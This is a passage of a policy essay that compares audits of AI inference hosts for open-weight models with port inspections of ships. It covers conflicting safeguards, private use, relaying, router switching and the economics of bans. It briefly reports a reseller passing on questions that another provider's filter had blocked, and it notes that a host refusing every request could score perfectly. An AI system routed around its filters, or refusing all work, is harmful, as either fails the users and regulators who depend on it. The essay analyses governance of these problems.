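Ship inspectors check ships against conventions that governments have already agreed on, but there are no such conventions for AI hosts. Auditors might fail a host when it helps with a clearly criminal request, but they would then be testing the model's trained refusals along with the host's filter, so the same host could pass with one model and fail with another.

Some safeguards conflict with other goals of customers and governments. A host that stores nothing would pass a privacy test but fail one for abuse monitoring. Chinese auditors might fail a host for answering a question about protests in Hong Kong, while European auditors might fail it for refusing. Auditors would also have to count unnecessary refusals, or a host could get a perfect score by refusing every request. Such a host would have been useless to Hugging Face's responders, who needed help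 with real attack commands.

The easiest failures to agree on would be narrow ones, such as producing child sexual abuse material or leaving accounts open after repeated reports of abuse. An inspection limited to these would miss most of the misuse that worries people about GLM-5.3. But ship inspections also began with a short list, and governments added pollution to it after the *Amoco Cadiz* wreck.

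### Where the comparison with ships breaks down

Inspectors can examine a ship in port because it is a large object in one place at a time. But anyone with enough hardware can copy an open-weight model and run it privately, where no inspector would know about it. Ansari concludes that there is no shared system for monitoring private use. Some networks also split a model across many people's machines, so no single operator handles the whole request.

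One reply is that running a model privately is expensive. Ord argues that published weights are worth less to whoever downloads them when the model needs a lot of computing for each answer, because the user still has to pay to run it. Kimi K3 is too large for most individuals to run. But smaller models keep improving, and noze counted three days' worth of compressed copies of GLM-5.3 that a laboratory could run. Cost deters casual misuse better than it deters an organized criminal group.

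Private operators aren't part of the competition that inspections are meant to restrain. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 in a basement doesn't undercut a host that pays for filters. Inspections could therefore slow a race to the bottom among commercial hosts but do little about determined attackers, much as port inspections improve ordinary trade but not the shadow fleet.

Hosts can also relay traffic through other companies. A ship has to reach the port itself, but a host that France has barred can sell to a company in another country, which resells the answers in France. In a small example of relaying, NanoGPT passed on questions that Moonshot's own filter had blocked.

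Relaying isn't unique to AI, since cargo from a banned ship can reach Europe on another vessel. The relay needs paying customers in France, which gives French authorities someone to hold responsible. They could require anyone reselling inference to name the hosts behind it and refuse any that are blacklisted. Z.ai's license instead exempts relays. A duty on resellers would work less well against small, short-lived ones, such as "shadow APIs".

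Finally, customers can replace a host overnight. Opper lists 27 routes to GLM-5.3, so shutting out one host would barely inconvenience anyone. This partly helps the inspector. Port authorities may hesitate to detain a ship because that delays cargo for importers who did nothing wrong, but a router can drop a bad host without interrupting its customers' work.

The penalty would still have to last long enough to cancel what a host gains by dropping safeguards. Suppose the host from the earlier example, which sells 1 trillion tokens a month, makes all its sales through routers. Without safeguards it makes a profit of $170,000 a month, which comes to $1.1 million a year more than it would make with them. If its costs stopped along with its sales, a ban would have to last about six and a half months in a year to cancel that gain. If it had to keep paying for idle machines, a little under three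 months would be enough, which is about the minimum for a first ban under the Paris agreement.

The owner of a banned host can also close the company and open a new one with a clean record. This is harder with ships, because a ship keeps the same identification number from construction to scrapping, so a ban stays with it. Hosts have no such number, but auditors could track their owners, payment accounts and data center contracts. A determined owner can change these at some expense. Routers could also send a new host only a small share of requests until it had passed enough audits. A good record would then take a long time to replace, but the rule would also protect established hosts from honest newcomers.
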